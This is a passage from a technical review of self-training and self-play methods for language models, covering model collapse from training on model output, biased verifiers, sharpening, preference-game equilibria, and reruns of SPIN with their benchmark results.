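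Diversity therefore remains only among outputs that tie for the highest reward. A reward difference of 0.01 leads to the same result as a difference of 1, but takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

Real data prevent this outcome, at the cost of a smaller gain in reward. If each round mixes $\nu$ selected outputs with each real example, and training starts from the real distribution, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

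$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) \leq -\log\big(1 - \nu(K-1)\big) \qquad\text{for}\quad \nu < \frac{1}{K-1}$$

With four options per choice, the theorem requires more than three real examples for each selected one. The bound can be very loose. In the two-response example, with $K = 2$ and two real examples per selected one, A's share settles at 55.7%, where the KL divergence is 0.0065 and the bound is 0.69.

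None of this makes the reward correct. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model in image experiments with malicious curators.

### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

A filter can also accept or reject each example separately. Earlier analyses assumed a verifier that is always right, or one that faces only random label errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows the verifier to be systematically wrong. The task is again linear regression, with true parameters $\theta^*$. The verifier accepts an example if its label is close enough to the prediction from the verifier's own parameters, $\theta_c$. The current model generates labels, the verifier filters them, and the next model trains on what remains.

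Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters after $k$ rounds, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, and $n_j$ the number of accepted examples per input direction in round $j$. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some $q$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \;\leq\; q^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + d\sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{q^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

The first term shrinks geometrically, and the second goes to zero if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The model then converges to $\theta_c$, which equals $\theta^*$ only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges to. The proof uses synthetic inputs arranged along orthogonal directions, but Yi and colleagues expect similar results for other designs.

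This explains how filtered training can help at first and then do harm. Suppose the true parameter is 0, the verifier's estimate of it is 1, the model starts at $-2$, and each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's estimate. The model moves to $-0.5$, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped training after the second round would see only improvement.

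One round of training on filtered model output generally helps when it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. A model trained on little real data can gain the most, and even a moderately biased verifier may improve it.

### Sharpening: the model as its own judge

Some methods use no outside verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, but it may make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can often recognize a good response more easily than produce one. "Sharpening" means training the model to produce the responses it already rates highest.

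In their theory, the rating of a response is its log-probability under the base model, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$. Let $y^*(x)$ be the most likely response to a prompt. A model counts as sharpened if, for all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. One algorithm samples $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes on the results. Another applies a DPO-like loss with the log-probability as the reward. Its exact solution is

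$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If three possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, then setting $\beta = 0.1$ changes these to 81%, 19% and 0.5%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 81% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 19% if the second is. The theorem guarantees that probability concentrates on the most likely answer in both cases. Whether this improves the model depends on how often the most likely answer is a good one, which is an empirical question.

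The number of samples needed depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

For the algorithm that keeps the best of $N$ samples, the fraction of prompts that remain unsharpened is at most about

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\, n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The proof requires that the class contain the distribution of best-of-$N$ responses. Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that sample the same number of responses for every prompt and read off their probabilities. In the worst case, these need a total number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. An algorithm that adapts the number of responses to each prompt can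 get around this bound and reduce the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

Coverage gets worse as answers get longer. If the most likely answer always has probability 0.2, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 5. If it is a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about $10^{60}$, and no feasible number of samples would contain it. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that language models cover desirable responses well, but a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, while $y^*(x)$ is normally a single string. They therefore extend their results to responses that are only approximately the most likely, which weakens the coverage requirement.

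The DPO-like algorithm also needs a margin between the probabilities of the most likely response and the next. If the margin is small, training must be very precise to separate the two, and the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the relative difference. However, a version that actively explores can avoid the dependence on coverage when the policy class has suitable structure.

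### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Self-rewarding training repeats this process, with each new model judging its own responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again uses log-probability as the reward, although the self-rewarding systems that motivate the paper usually have the model evaluate its answers explicitly. An exact round raises the current policy to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales it. With $\beta = 1$, the answer with 40% probability in the earlier example rises to 46%, 58%, 73%, 89% and 99% over five rounds.

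Their main theorem covers training on $n$ pairs of responses per round. It assumes realizability and a small $\beta$, at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. After $T$ rounds, the fraction of prompts for which the model gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\Big)$$

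$\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the initial model. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its top response for any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two responses. Because the second term shrinks exponentially with $T$, Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting point.

The definition of $c$ undermines that conclusion. The minimum includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$, an average of inverse probabilities, cannot exceed $1/c$, the largest of them. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. A weak initial model permanently affects the bound through $c$. Fu and colleagues say that $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ dominates $1/\sqrt{c}$ when the initial model is poor, which their definition rules out. Iteration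 may still help in practice, but this bound does not prove that it does.

The guarantee also concerns the model's confidence, not the quality of its responses. Huang and colleagues at least fix the target as the base model's most likely response. In the theorem of Fu and colleagues, the target is the final model's top response, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies the guarantee. They describe the result as a safeguard against model collapse. However, almost all the probability ends up on one response per prompt, so the theorem comes close to guaranteeing collapse if collapse includes loss of diversity.

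### Where each process ends

The same starting policy can reach very different limits under these theorems. In the table, $p_{\text{data}}$ and the initial policy both choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the people who select outputs rate B one point higher than A. The accumulation row assumes 1,000 examples per round, and the other rows with real data or selection assume unlimited samples. In the rows with selection, people choose between two outputs at a time, and the mixed version has two real examples for each selected one.

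| Training data in each round | Limit | A's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New model output only | A single response, determined by chance | 100% in four runs out of five, otherwise 0% |
| All earlier data and new output | A bounded error around $p_{\text{data}}$ | 80%, with a typical error of up to 1.6 points |
| Real data and new output in fixed shares | $p_{\text{data}}$, if the model class contains it | 80% |
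| Selected output only | The highest reward | 0% |
| Real data and selected output | A compromise between $p_{\text{data}}$ and the reward | 76% |
| Output that the model rates highest | The initial model's most likely response | 100% |

In the fourth row, the average reward rises every round while the policy moves steadily away from $p_{\text{data}}$. A developer tracking only that reward could not tell this run from one approaching the demonstrations.

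## Small experiments where the right answer is known

Nobody can measure how far a real language model is from the equilibrium of its preference game. The duality gap, which measures this distance, depends on the best rival among all policies over the possible responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{901}$ responses of 200 tokens. In a game with three responses, the gap is easy to calculate. A rival's win rate is an average over its responses, so no rival does better than one that always gives the single best response. Checking each of the three responses therefore gives the exact gap after every update. In experiments on training on model output, researchers can measure the error just as directly if they choose the original distribution themselves.

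### A preference cycle with three responses

Liu and colleagues compared six algorithms on a game with one prompt and three responses. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

B usually beats A, C usually beats B, and A usually beats C. The only equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every algorithm started from the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Always answering C beats this starting policy 64% of the time, so the initial duality gap is 0.28. The step size $\eta$ was 0.3, and the two regularized methods used $\tau = 0.1$.

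| Algorithm | Update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Exact win rates | Moves away from the equilibrium |
| Iterative IPO | The same update, from sampled preferences | Cycles |
| SPPO | Nearly the same update, with an approximate normalizing constant | Cycles |
| Iterative DPO | Repeated DPO on new comparisons | Jumps between almost deterministic policies |
| INPO | Penalty toward the initial policy | Settles away from the equilibrium |
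| COMAL | Penalty toward a reference that it updates | Reaches the equilibrium |

IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss and does not assume a Bradley–Terry model. When its loss is minimized exactly, the result is the multiplicative weights update, so its cycling matches the theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that iterative DPO fails more abruptly because each round makes one response almost certain. The next round's comparisons favour whichever response beats it, and the process has no stopping point because no response beats all the others.

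As its theorem predicts, INPO converged to the equilibrium of the regularized game rather than the original game. Solving the formula for $\pi_\tau$ with these settings gives about 27.5% A, 28.0% B and 44.5% C. A rival that always answers C beats that policy 52.9% of the time. This is much lower than the initial 64%, but more INPO updates would not reduce it further.

COMAL's gap fell to the order of $10^{-11}$ over 200 regularized games of 25 updates each, although the run did not meet the conditions of COMAL's own theory. The linear rate that Liu and colleagues prove for each game requires a step size of at most 0.196 at $\tau = 0.1$, and they used 0.3. Twenty-five updates are also far too few to guarantee the accuracy required by their theorem on approximate solutions. For MPO, the closely related method, Wang and colleagues bound the gap after $N$ approximately solved games by a multiple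 of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.07 at $N = 200$. Their proof uses squared Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a run that breaks them may still converge.

The test provides little evidence about the effect of sampling noise. Liu and colleagues ran versions that used only sampled preferences, but they gave every algorithm enough samples per iteration that COMAL behaved as it did with exact win rates. They also tested only one game, from one starting point, and that game's equilibrium uses all three responses, as their main theorem requires.

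### The price of regularization

Wang and colleagues present two small tests. The first uses Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck and a known equilibrium. Even in a game this small, standard deep reinforcement learning methods did poorly at reducing the duality gap of their latest policy. This suggests that the problem is not limited to preference games, but poker has hidden cards and several moves, so the result is only indirect evidence about the preference game.

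The second test compares mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, with a version that adds a penalty toward a reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy circles the equilibrium. A stronger penalty makes the policy settle faster, but further from the equilibrium of the original game.

The table quantifies this trade-off for the three-response game above. It gives the regularized equilibrium for three values of $\tau$, with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference. The last column is the number of updates after which the theorem of Liu and colleagues, at its largest permitted step size, guarantees a tenfold reduction in KL divergence from that equilibrium.

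| $\tau$ | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Strongest rival wins | Updates for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18%, 47%, 34% | 63.3% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 27%, 28%, 45% | 52.9% | 234 |
| 0.01 | 36%, 27%, 37% | 50.5% | 23,000 |

With $\tau = 1$, training converges almost immediately, but the final policy is hardly less exploitable than the initial one, so a run can look stable without much progress.

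### Random games, sampled updates and a small network

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on random games instead of one constructed by hand. They drew the win probability for each pair of responses uniformly between 0 and 1, which produces many cycles, and measured the duality gap of the regularized game. They tested exact and sampled updates, each with the policy stored as a table (10 responses) and as a neural network (100 responses).

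In the exact tabular runs, EGPO's gap shrank by a constant factor per update at all three regularization strengths, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.1 the step size was about twice what the EGPO theorem permits, so here too the method converged under conditions the proof doesn't cover. The guaranteed rate is slow when regularization is weak. Reducing the gap tenfold takes about 230 updates at a strength of 0.1 with the step size used there, 11,500 at 0.01, and 11.5 million at 0.001.

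The baselines are at least as informative:

- Regularized multiplicative weights, which Zhou and colleagues call Online IPO 1, performed about as well as EGPO except under weak regularization. They list it as having a guarantee only for the average policy. But its exact update is the one for which Liu and colleagues prove linear convergence of the last policy, so the newer theorem explains the result.
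- Online IPO 2 did not converge linearly, even with exact gradients and a table.
- Nash-MD converged linearly, but to a policy with a larger gap.
- Nash-MD-PG, which replaces the exact update with policy gradient steps, converged only under strong regularization.

EGPO's advantage over Online IPO 1 comes partly from comparing the two at an equal number of updates. Each EGPO update measures win rates twice, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so EGPO gets twice as many measurements.

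The loss in version 1 of Online IPO compares pairs of responses drawn uniformly from the list, while the loss in version 2 compares pairs drawn from the current policy. With ten responses, a given response appears in 19% of uniformly drawn pairs. If the current policy gives it a probability of 0.001, it appears in only 0.2% of the pairs drawn from that policy, so the loss barely corrects its probability. Broad coverage of the responses therefore mattered in these games even without sampling noise.

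For the sampled runs, Zhou and colleagues estimated each loss from 100 samples. Their theorem says that noise leaves the convergence rate unchanged but adds a constant error. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a win-rate estimate and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of responses, the bound on the remaining KL divergence is

$$\frac{4\sigma^2 \log(3|\mathcal{Y}|)}{\beta}$$

Estimating each response's win rate from 100 comparisons gives a $\sigma^2$ of at most 0.0025. With 10 responses and $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is then 3.4. A policy that chooses uniformly at random is never further than 2.3 from the equilibrium, so at this noise level the theorem doesn't guarantee a result any closer to the equilibrium than random choice.

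The actual effect of noise can be much smaller. In a linear approximation that ignores how responses affect one another's win rates, noise gives each logit (the number a policy turns into a probability) a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\eta\sigma^2/(2\beta)}$. This is 0.05 at the exact test's step size of 0.02, and 0.005 at the sampled tabular test's step size of 0.0002. The smaller steps average out more of the noise, but each guaranteed tenfold reduction then takes about 1.2 million updates.

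The network was a three-layer perceptron with ten hidden units. These games have no prompts, so its only input was random noise, and the test does not measure how learning about one prompt changes the answers to another. The exact network runs used $\beta = 0.01$, but the runs that combined a network with sampling used stronger regularization, $\beta = 0.1$. None of the four settings therefore combines a network, sampling noise and weak regularization, the combination closest to practice. Zhou and colleagues plot the sampled and network runs in an appendix, but base their written conclusions about convergence on the exact tabular runs.

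### Repeated training on model output

Controlled experiments on self-consuming training start from a known distribution or a fixed set of real text. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fitted a mixture of Gaussians to samples from the previous fit. After 2,000 generations, the fitted distribution had shrunk almost to a point, as one would expect from the formula for a single Gaussian.

They then repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the training passages, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. When later models trained only on generated text, performance on real text fell over the generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. This result agrees with the Gaussian example,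 where a fixed share of fresh real data keeps the error bounded.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation by pretraining small transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple stories. Loss on held-out stories rose over the generations when new output replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data. The result was the same across model sizes and architectures, and for generators of images and molecular structures.

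Accumulation makes each training set larger than the last, which a developer may not be able to afford. An intermediate option keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of fixed size $n$. In the Gaussian example with known variance $v$, one can work out what happens to the error in the mean. At generation $i$, the pool holds $i$ batches, and the random subset adds an error with variance $(v/n)(1 - 1/i)$ to the pool's own. The next batch inherits that error and adds its own sampling error, but makes up only $1/(i+1)$ of the new pool. Adding these contributions gives a limit of

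$$\Big(\frac{\pi^2}{2} - 2\Big)\frac{v}{n} \approx 2.93\,\frac{v}{n}$$

This is higher than the 1.64 for full accumulation, so training on a fixed-size subset is somewhat less accurate, but it still keeps the mean from drifting without limit.

Yi and colleagues tested filtering by an imperfect verifier on simulated regressions and on image generators trained on handwritten digits. As their theorem predicts, filtered data improved the models at first, but the gains levelled off and could reverse when the verifier was biased. The known right answer was essential for detecting this, because a model that moves closer to the verifier's judgments appears to improve throughout when it is scored by the verifier.

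### How far the results carry over to language models

The simplest preference games satisfy most of the theorems' assumptions by construction. A table of three probabilities can represent any policy, the judge's preferences are known and never change, and no response is too rare to appear. Exact updates also remove optimization and sampling error. Success under these conditions supports the mathematics but is weak evidence about a model that meets none of them. Liu and colleagues say that COMAL lacks a provable guarantee for practical language model training, because the losses can be highly non-convex.

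Failures in small experiments carry over to language models better than successes do. If an algorithm cycles with three responses, exact updates and a perfect judge, that is a counterexample to any general guarantee that its last policy converges, and using a larger network does not change that. The same game arises in language model training whenever a prompt has three plausible answers with cyclic preferences. How much harm this does in a particular run depends on the strength of the cycle and the length of training.

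In Liu and colleagues' game, cycling takes many updates to become visible. Near the equilibrium, multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.3$ takes about 100 updates to complete one cycle. Over the first three updates from their starting point, the strongest rival's win rate falls from 64.0% to 63.7%, while the KL divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.122 to 0.123. Anyone who stopped there would see a small improvement and no sign of a cycle.

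Real preferences may well form weaker cycles than one with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. In the earlier example of a population split 60/40, no response beats another more than 53.6% of the time, and one cycle around the equilibrium takes about 2,000 updates at the same step size. Language model runs use nominal step sizes in the hundreds but stop well short of the exact update, so it is unknown how much of a cycle three iterations cover.

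Short runs also undermine the guarantee for the average policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that with about three iterations, a developer could deploy the mixture of all the policies. But averaging helps when the policies lie on different sides of the equilibrium, and the first three policies in this game all lie on the same side. The strongest rival still beats their mixture 63.9% of the time.

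EGPO's success depends on drawing pairs uniformly from all responses, as its theory assumes. This can only be approximated with a language model, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless. For their language model runs, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, which flattens its probabilities, and allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each position. This broadens the samples, but they still come from the current policy, as did the pairs with which Online IPO 2 failed to converge linearly.

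The difference between replacing and accumulating data is the result most likely to carry over to current models, because it has already been found both in formulas and in neural networks trained on finite samples of text. It arises because sampling errors build up, which can happen without exact minimization or a game with a known equilibrium. The size of the effect is less certain, since the small models started out weaker than current ones and trained on narrower text.

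## Language model runs that imitate demonstrations

SPIN raised average benchmark scores in its original run and in most reruns, but this does not show that the policy approached $p_{\text{data}}$. Likelihoods recorded during training suggest that it sometimes moved away.

### The original run

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and ran four iterations. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and finally 63.16. Because the gains shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19, they concluded that the model had reached "a limiting point".

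The gains resemble those of a converging process, but the first three iterations used $\lambda = 0.1$, where exact updates diverge. With $\lambda = 2$, exact updates halve the error in every iteration, so if the score depended linearly on the error, a first gain of 2.66 would be followed by gains of 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33.

The lower learning rate of the last two iterations and the larger $\lambda$ of the last one could also have shrunk the gains by themselves. With $\lambda = 5$, raising the probability of each token in a 200-token demonstration by less than 0.5% is enough to reduce the loss on a pair to 0.01, whereas $\lambda = 0.1$ requires a 26% rise per token. One would therefore expect a small gain in the last iteration even if the model was still far from $p_{\text{data}}$.

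The change in score also varied widely between benchmarks. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 12.2 points, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 11.2. Together they account for more than three quarters of the net gain. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 0.9 and 0.5 points. None of the six benchmarks measures how closely the model's answers match the distribution of answers in UltraChat.

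Chen and colleagues also compare individual answers and find that later models are usually more concise and closer to the demonstrations. In one less clear example, a user asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. In the demonstration, the assistant says that it has no access to current data and refers the user to official statistics. The model from the third iteration begins with a similar disclaimer but then drops the demonstration's caution about figures, citing a consultancy report and giving growth forecasts to one decimal place.

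UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so to the extent that SPIN brought Zephyr closer to the demonstrations, it trained Zephyr to imitate other language models. That may be a good way to improve a small model, but it is weak evidence that self-play can replace human data.

### Reruns of SPIN

Three later papers reran SPIN as a baseline for a new method. The table gives SPIN's average score before training and after each iteration. The averages for Li and colleagues are the means of the four benchmark scores they report for each model.

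| Run | Starting model | Benchmarks | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 6 | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | |
| *SPACE* | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| *SPACE* | Mistral-7B | 10 | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
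| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Mistral-7B | 10 | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 63.24 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | | |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B, instruction-following | 4 | 63.16 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | | |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 4 | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | | |

The new method did better in each case. *SPACE* reports that its method's score on Mistral-7B rose in every iteration and reached 52.43 after five. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that T-SPIN's score rose steadily, to 45.02 on Mistral-7B and 43.47 on Zephyr-7B. In the runs by Li and colleagues, SPIF reached 66.67 on Qwen3-4B, 65.53 on Mistral-7B and 74.02 on Qwen3-14B.

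### Why the runs disagree

The results of the original run and the *SPACE* rerun on Zephyr-7B begin to disagree only in the fourth iteration. On the six benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, *SPACE* reports average scores of 57.39 before training and 59.24, 60.46 and 61.18 after the first three iterations. This is a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 in the original run. In the fourth iteration, the original run gained 0.19 points, while the rerun lost 0.60.

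That is also the iteration in which Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 5. If the rerun kept a small $\lambda$ and a high learning rate, continued large updates could explain the decline. But neither *SPACE* nor *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives these settings for its SPIN runs, so this is a guess. One known difference is that Chen and colleagues mixed in answers from the previous iteration, while the reruns used only new ones.

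The choice of benchmarks explains much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. They used ARC (science questions), MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and WinoGrande. On these four, SPIN's average score on Mistral-7B in *SPACE* also rises mostly steadily, from 69.0 before training to 69.2, 69.2, 69.6, 69.9 and 69.7 in successive iterations. The swings in the ten-benchmark average come largely from GSM8K, where SPIN scored 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. GSM8K accounts for three quarters of the fall in the fourth iteration.

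Some of the GSM8K swings may be chance differences between training runs. After two iterations of SPIN on Mistral-7B, *SPACE* reports a GSM8K score of 32.85, while *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports 39.67. Both papers report 37.68 for the model before SPIN, so the difference probably comes from training rather than the test. On about 1,000 problems, a score near 36% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too small to explain a difference of 6.8. Two runs of the same method can differ this much, so a fall of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that the method is unstable.

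These two reruns are not fully independent either. The papers share most of their authors, and all eight benchmark scores that appear in both for Zephyr-7B are identical after SPIN's third iteration, although the papers' scores differ before and after it. Li and colleagues used five random seeds, which makes their averages more reliable, but they don't report the spread between seeds in their main results.

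Everyone who ran these comparisons also had a method to promote, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. Li and colleagues' comparison of SPACE with SPIN is less prone to this problem because they proposed neither. After three iterations, SPACE led by 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B and by 0.3 on each of the other two models. In the SPACE paper's own run on Mistral-7B, SPACE led after three iterations by 2.5 points over ten benchmarks, and by 1.1 over the four that Li and colleagues used. SPACE probably has an advantage over SPIN, but a smaller one than its own paper suggests.

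### When demonstrations become less likely

*SPACE* tracked the reward of each response during training, defined as the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ from the SPIN loss. In SPIN's first iteration, rewards fell for both the demonstrations and the model's own answers. The gap between them widened, as the loss requires, but only because the rewards for the model's own answers fell faster.

This measurement bears directly on convergence. Averaged over demonstrations, the log-ratio equals the reduction in KL divergence from $p_{\text{data}}$:

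$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi_\theta)$$

The average starts at zero. If it falls below zero, the new policy is further from $p_{\text{data}}$ than the old one was. *SPACE* measured it on the training demonstrations, where a model usually scores better than it does on new ones, so a negative average there makes it likely that the true divergence increased.

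Benchmark scores can still rise while this happens. Suppose the demonstrations are split evenly between two correct answers, and the model gives each of them a probability of 40% and a wrong answer 20%. If training changes these probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, the model's expected score on a benchmark that checks only correctness rises from 80% to 98%. The KL divergence from $p_{\text{data}}$ also rises, from 0.223 to 0.236, because one of the correct answers has become too rare.

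For its own method, *SPACE* reports that the reward of demonstrations rose in the first iteration and then hovered around zero in the next two, and suggests that the model found a potential optimum and then explored its surroundings. By the equation above, the model moved closer to the training demonstrations in the first iteration and made little further progress in the next two. The method's benchmark average on Mistral-7B still rose by another 1.65 points in those two iterations, a gain that did not come from a large increase in the likelihood of the demonstrations.

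The gap between the rewards of demonstrations and generated answers also kept growing. *SPACE* interprets this as the model getting better at distinguishing them. If the model had reached $p_{\text{data}}$, its answers would have the same distribution as the demonstrations, and the average gap on new examples would be zero. A growing gap means either that the distributions still differed or that the model was memorizing which training responses were demonstrations.

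### When the model prefers its own answers

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* compares log-likelihoods without dividing by the old policy's probability. Under SPIN, demonstrations were more likely than the model's own answers in the first iteration but less likely in the second and third. In nearly half of the individual samples from the second iteration on Zephyr-7B, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower likelihood than the model's answer. Under T-SPIN, demonstrations stayed more likely throughout.

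The paper treats the reversal under SPIN as a defect, but it is weaker evidence than the falling rewards. Let $H$ be the entropy of a distribution, which is the average of minus the log-probability of its own samples. For a policy $\pi$, the average log-likelihood of demonstrations minus that of the policy's own answers is

$$H(\pi) - H(p_{\text{data}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi)$$

This difference is zero at $p_{\text{data}}$ and negative for any policy with the same entropy as $p_{\text{data}}$ but a different distribution. It is therefore normal for an imperfect model to assign higher probability to its own answers than to the demonstrations. Its answers can also be more probable because they are shorter, since each extra token lowers the probability of a response.

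The consistently positive difference under T-SPIN is no better as a sign of convergence. It means that the model's answers are more varied than the demonstrations, or that the model has memorized the training demonstrations. T-SPIN's loss also directly increases the difference. A difference of zero would not show convergence either. In the earlier example where $p_{\text{data}}$ gives A 80% probability, a policy that gives A and B equal probability has a difference of zero.

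### Vanishing gradients

The gradient determines how training changes the parameters, and its norm measures the strength of that signal. Li and colleagues found that SPIN's gradient norm started near $10^4$ and quickly fell to about $10^{-4}$. It is more likely that the loss had become flat than that training had reached a minimum.

With logistic loss, each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\lambda g)$, where $g$ is the log-ratio gap between the demonstration and the model's answer. At the start of an iteration, $g = 0$ and the weight is 1/2. If the other factors stay about the same, the weight must fall by a factor of $10^8$ to explain the measurement. This requires $\lambda g$ to reach about 19, so the model must separate the demonstrations from the answers almost perfectly.

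If the model were at $p_{\text{data}}$, the gap would be near zero for most pairs, and each pair would keep a weight of about 1/2. The gradient would vanish only on average, because the gradients of individual pairs point in different directions. Averaging over a batch of 64 pairs typically leaves about an eighth of the gradient norm of a single pair, so it could not reduce the norm by a factor of $10^8$. The collapse is instead consistent with having one demonstration per prompt.

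SPIF gives each reward a finite target, and Li and colleagues found that its gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100. The loss therefore continued to provide a signal, but this doesn't show that the signal led the model to $p_{\text{data}}$. A norm in that range could come from sampling noise around a minimum or from training that still has far to go.

A finite target does not guarantee improvement. *SPACE* also tested S-IPO, which uses a squared-error loss to push the log-ratio gap toward a fixed value. $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point of this method by the same symmetry argument as for SPIN. Yet after five iterations of S-IPO, Mistral-7B's average was 48.42, the same as at the start, and Zephyr-7B's had fallen from 44.88 to 44.76.

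### Drawing the losing answers from older policies

Other researchers kept SPIN's loss but changed the model answers that go into it. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami and colleagues, 2024) takes these answers from a geometric mixture of past policies, according to the summary in *SPACE*. A geometric mixture raises each policy's probabilities to a power, multiplies them together, and rescales the result. Yang and colleagues (2025) instead filter the generated answers.

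For mixtures of two policies, the formula for exact SPIN updates shows how much this can help. Suppose the losing answers come from a geometric mixture with weight $a$ on the previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, and $1-a$ on the current one, while the current policy remains the reference. With $e_t$ again standing for the error in log-ratios between two responses, the update becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \frac{1}{\lambda}\big[(1-a)\,e_t + a\,e_{t-1}\big]$$

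The error shrinks to zero if $\lambda$ is greater than both $a$ and $\tfrac12 - a$. Without mixing, this is the familiar condition $\lambda > 1/2$. A weight of 1/4 on the previous policy relaxes it to $\lambda > 1/4$, the lowest threshold a mixture of two policies can achieve. Equal weights raise the threshold back to 1/2 because the update then reacts too strongly to old errors.

Chen and colleagues used an ordinary mixture of equal numbers of answers from the current and previous iterations. Near $p_{\text{data}}$, this behaves like a geometric mixture with equal weights, so it does not make exact updates stable at $\lambda = 0.1$. It may still have made the actual, incomplete training more stable.

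### Three methods with one optimum

In theory, SFT, SPACE and SPIN with a suitable $\lambda$ all have the same target, $p_{\text{data}}$. If each reached it, the models would give the same distribution of answers to prompts like those in training, and any differences in their scores on such prompts would be noise. A lasting difference would mean that at least one had not reached $p_{\text{data}}$.

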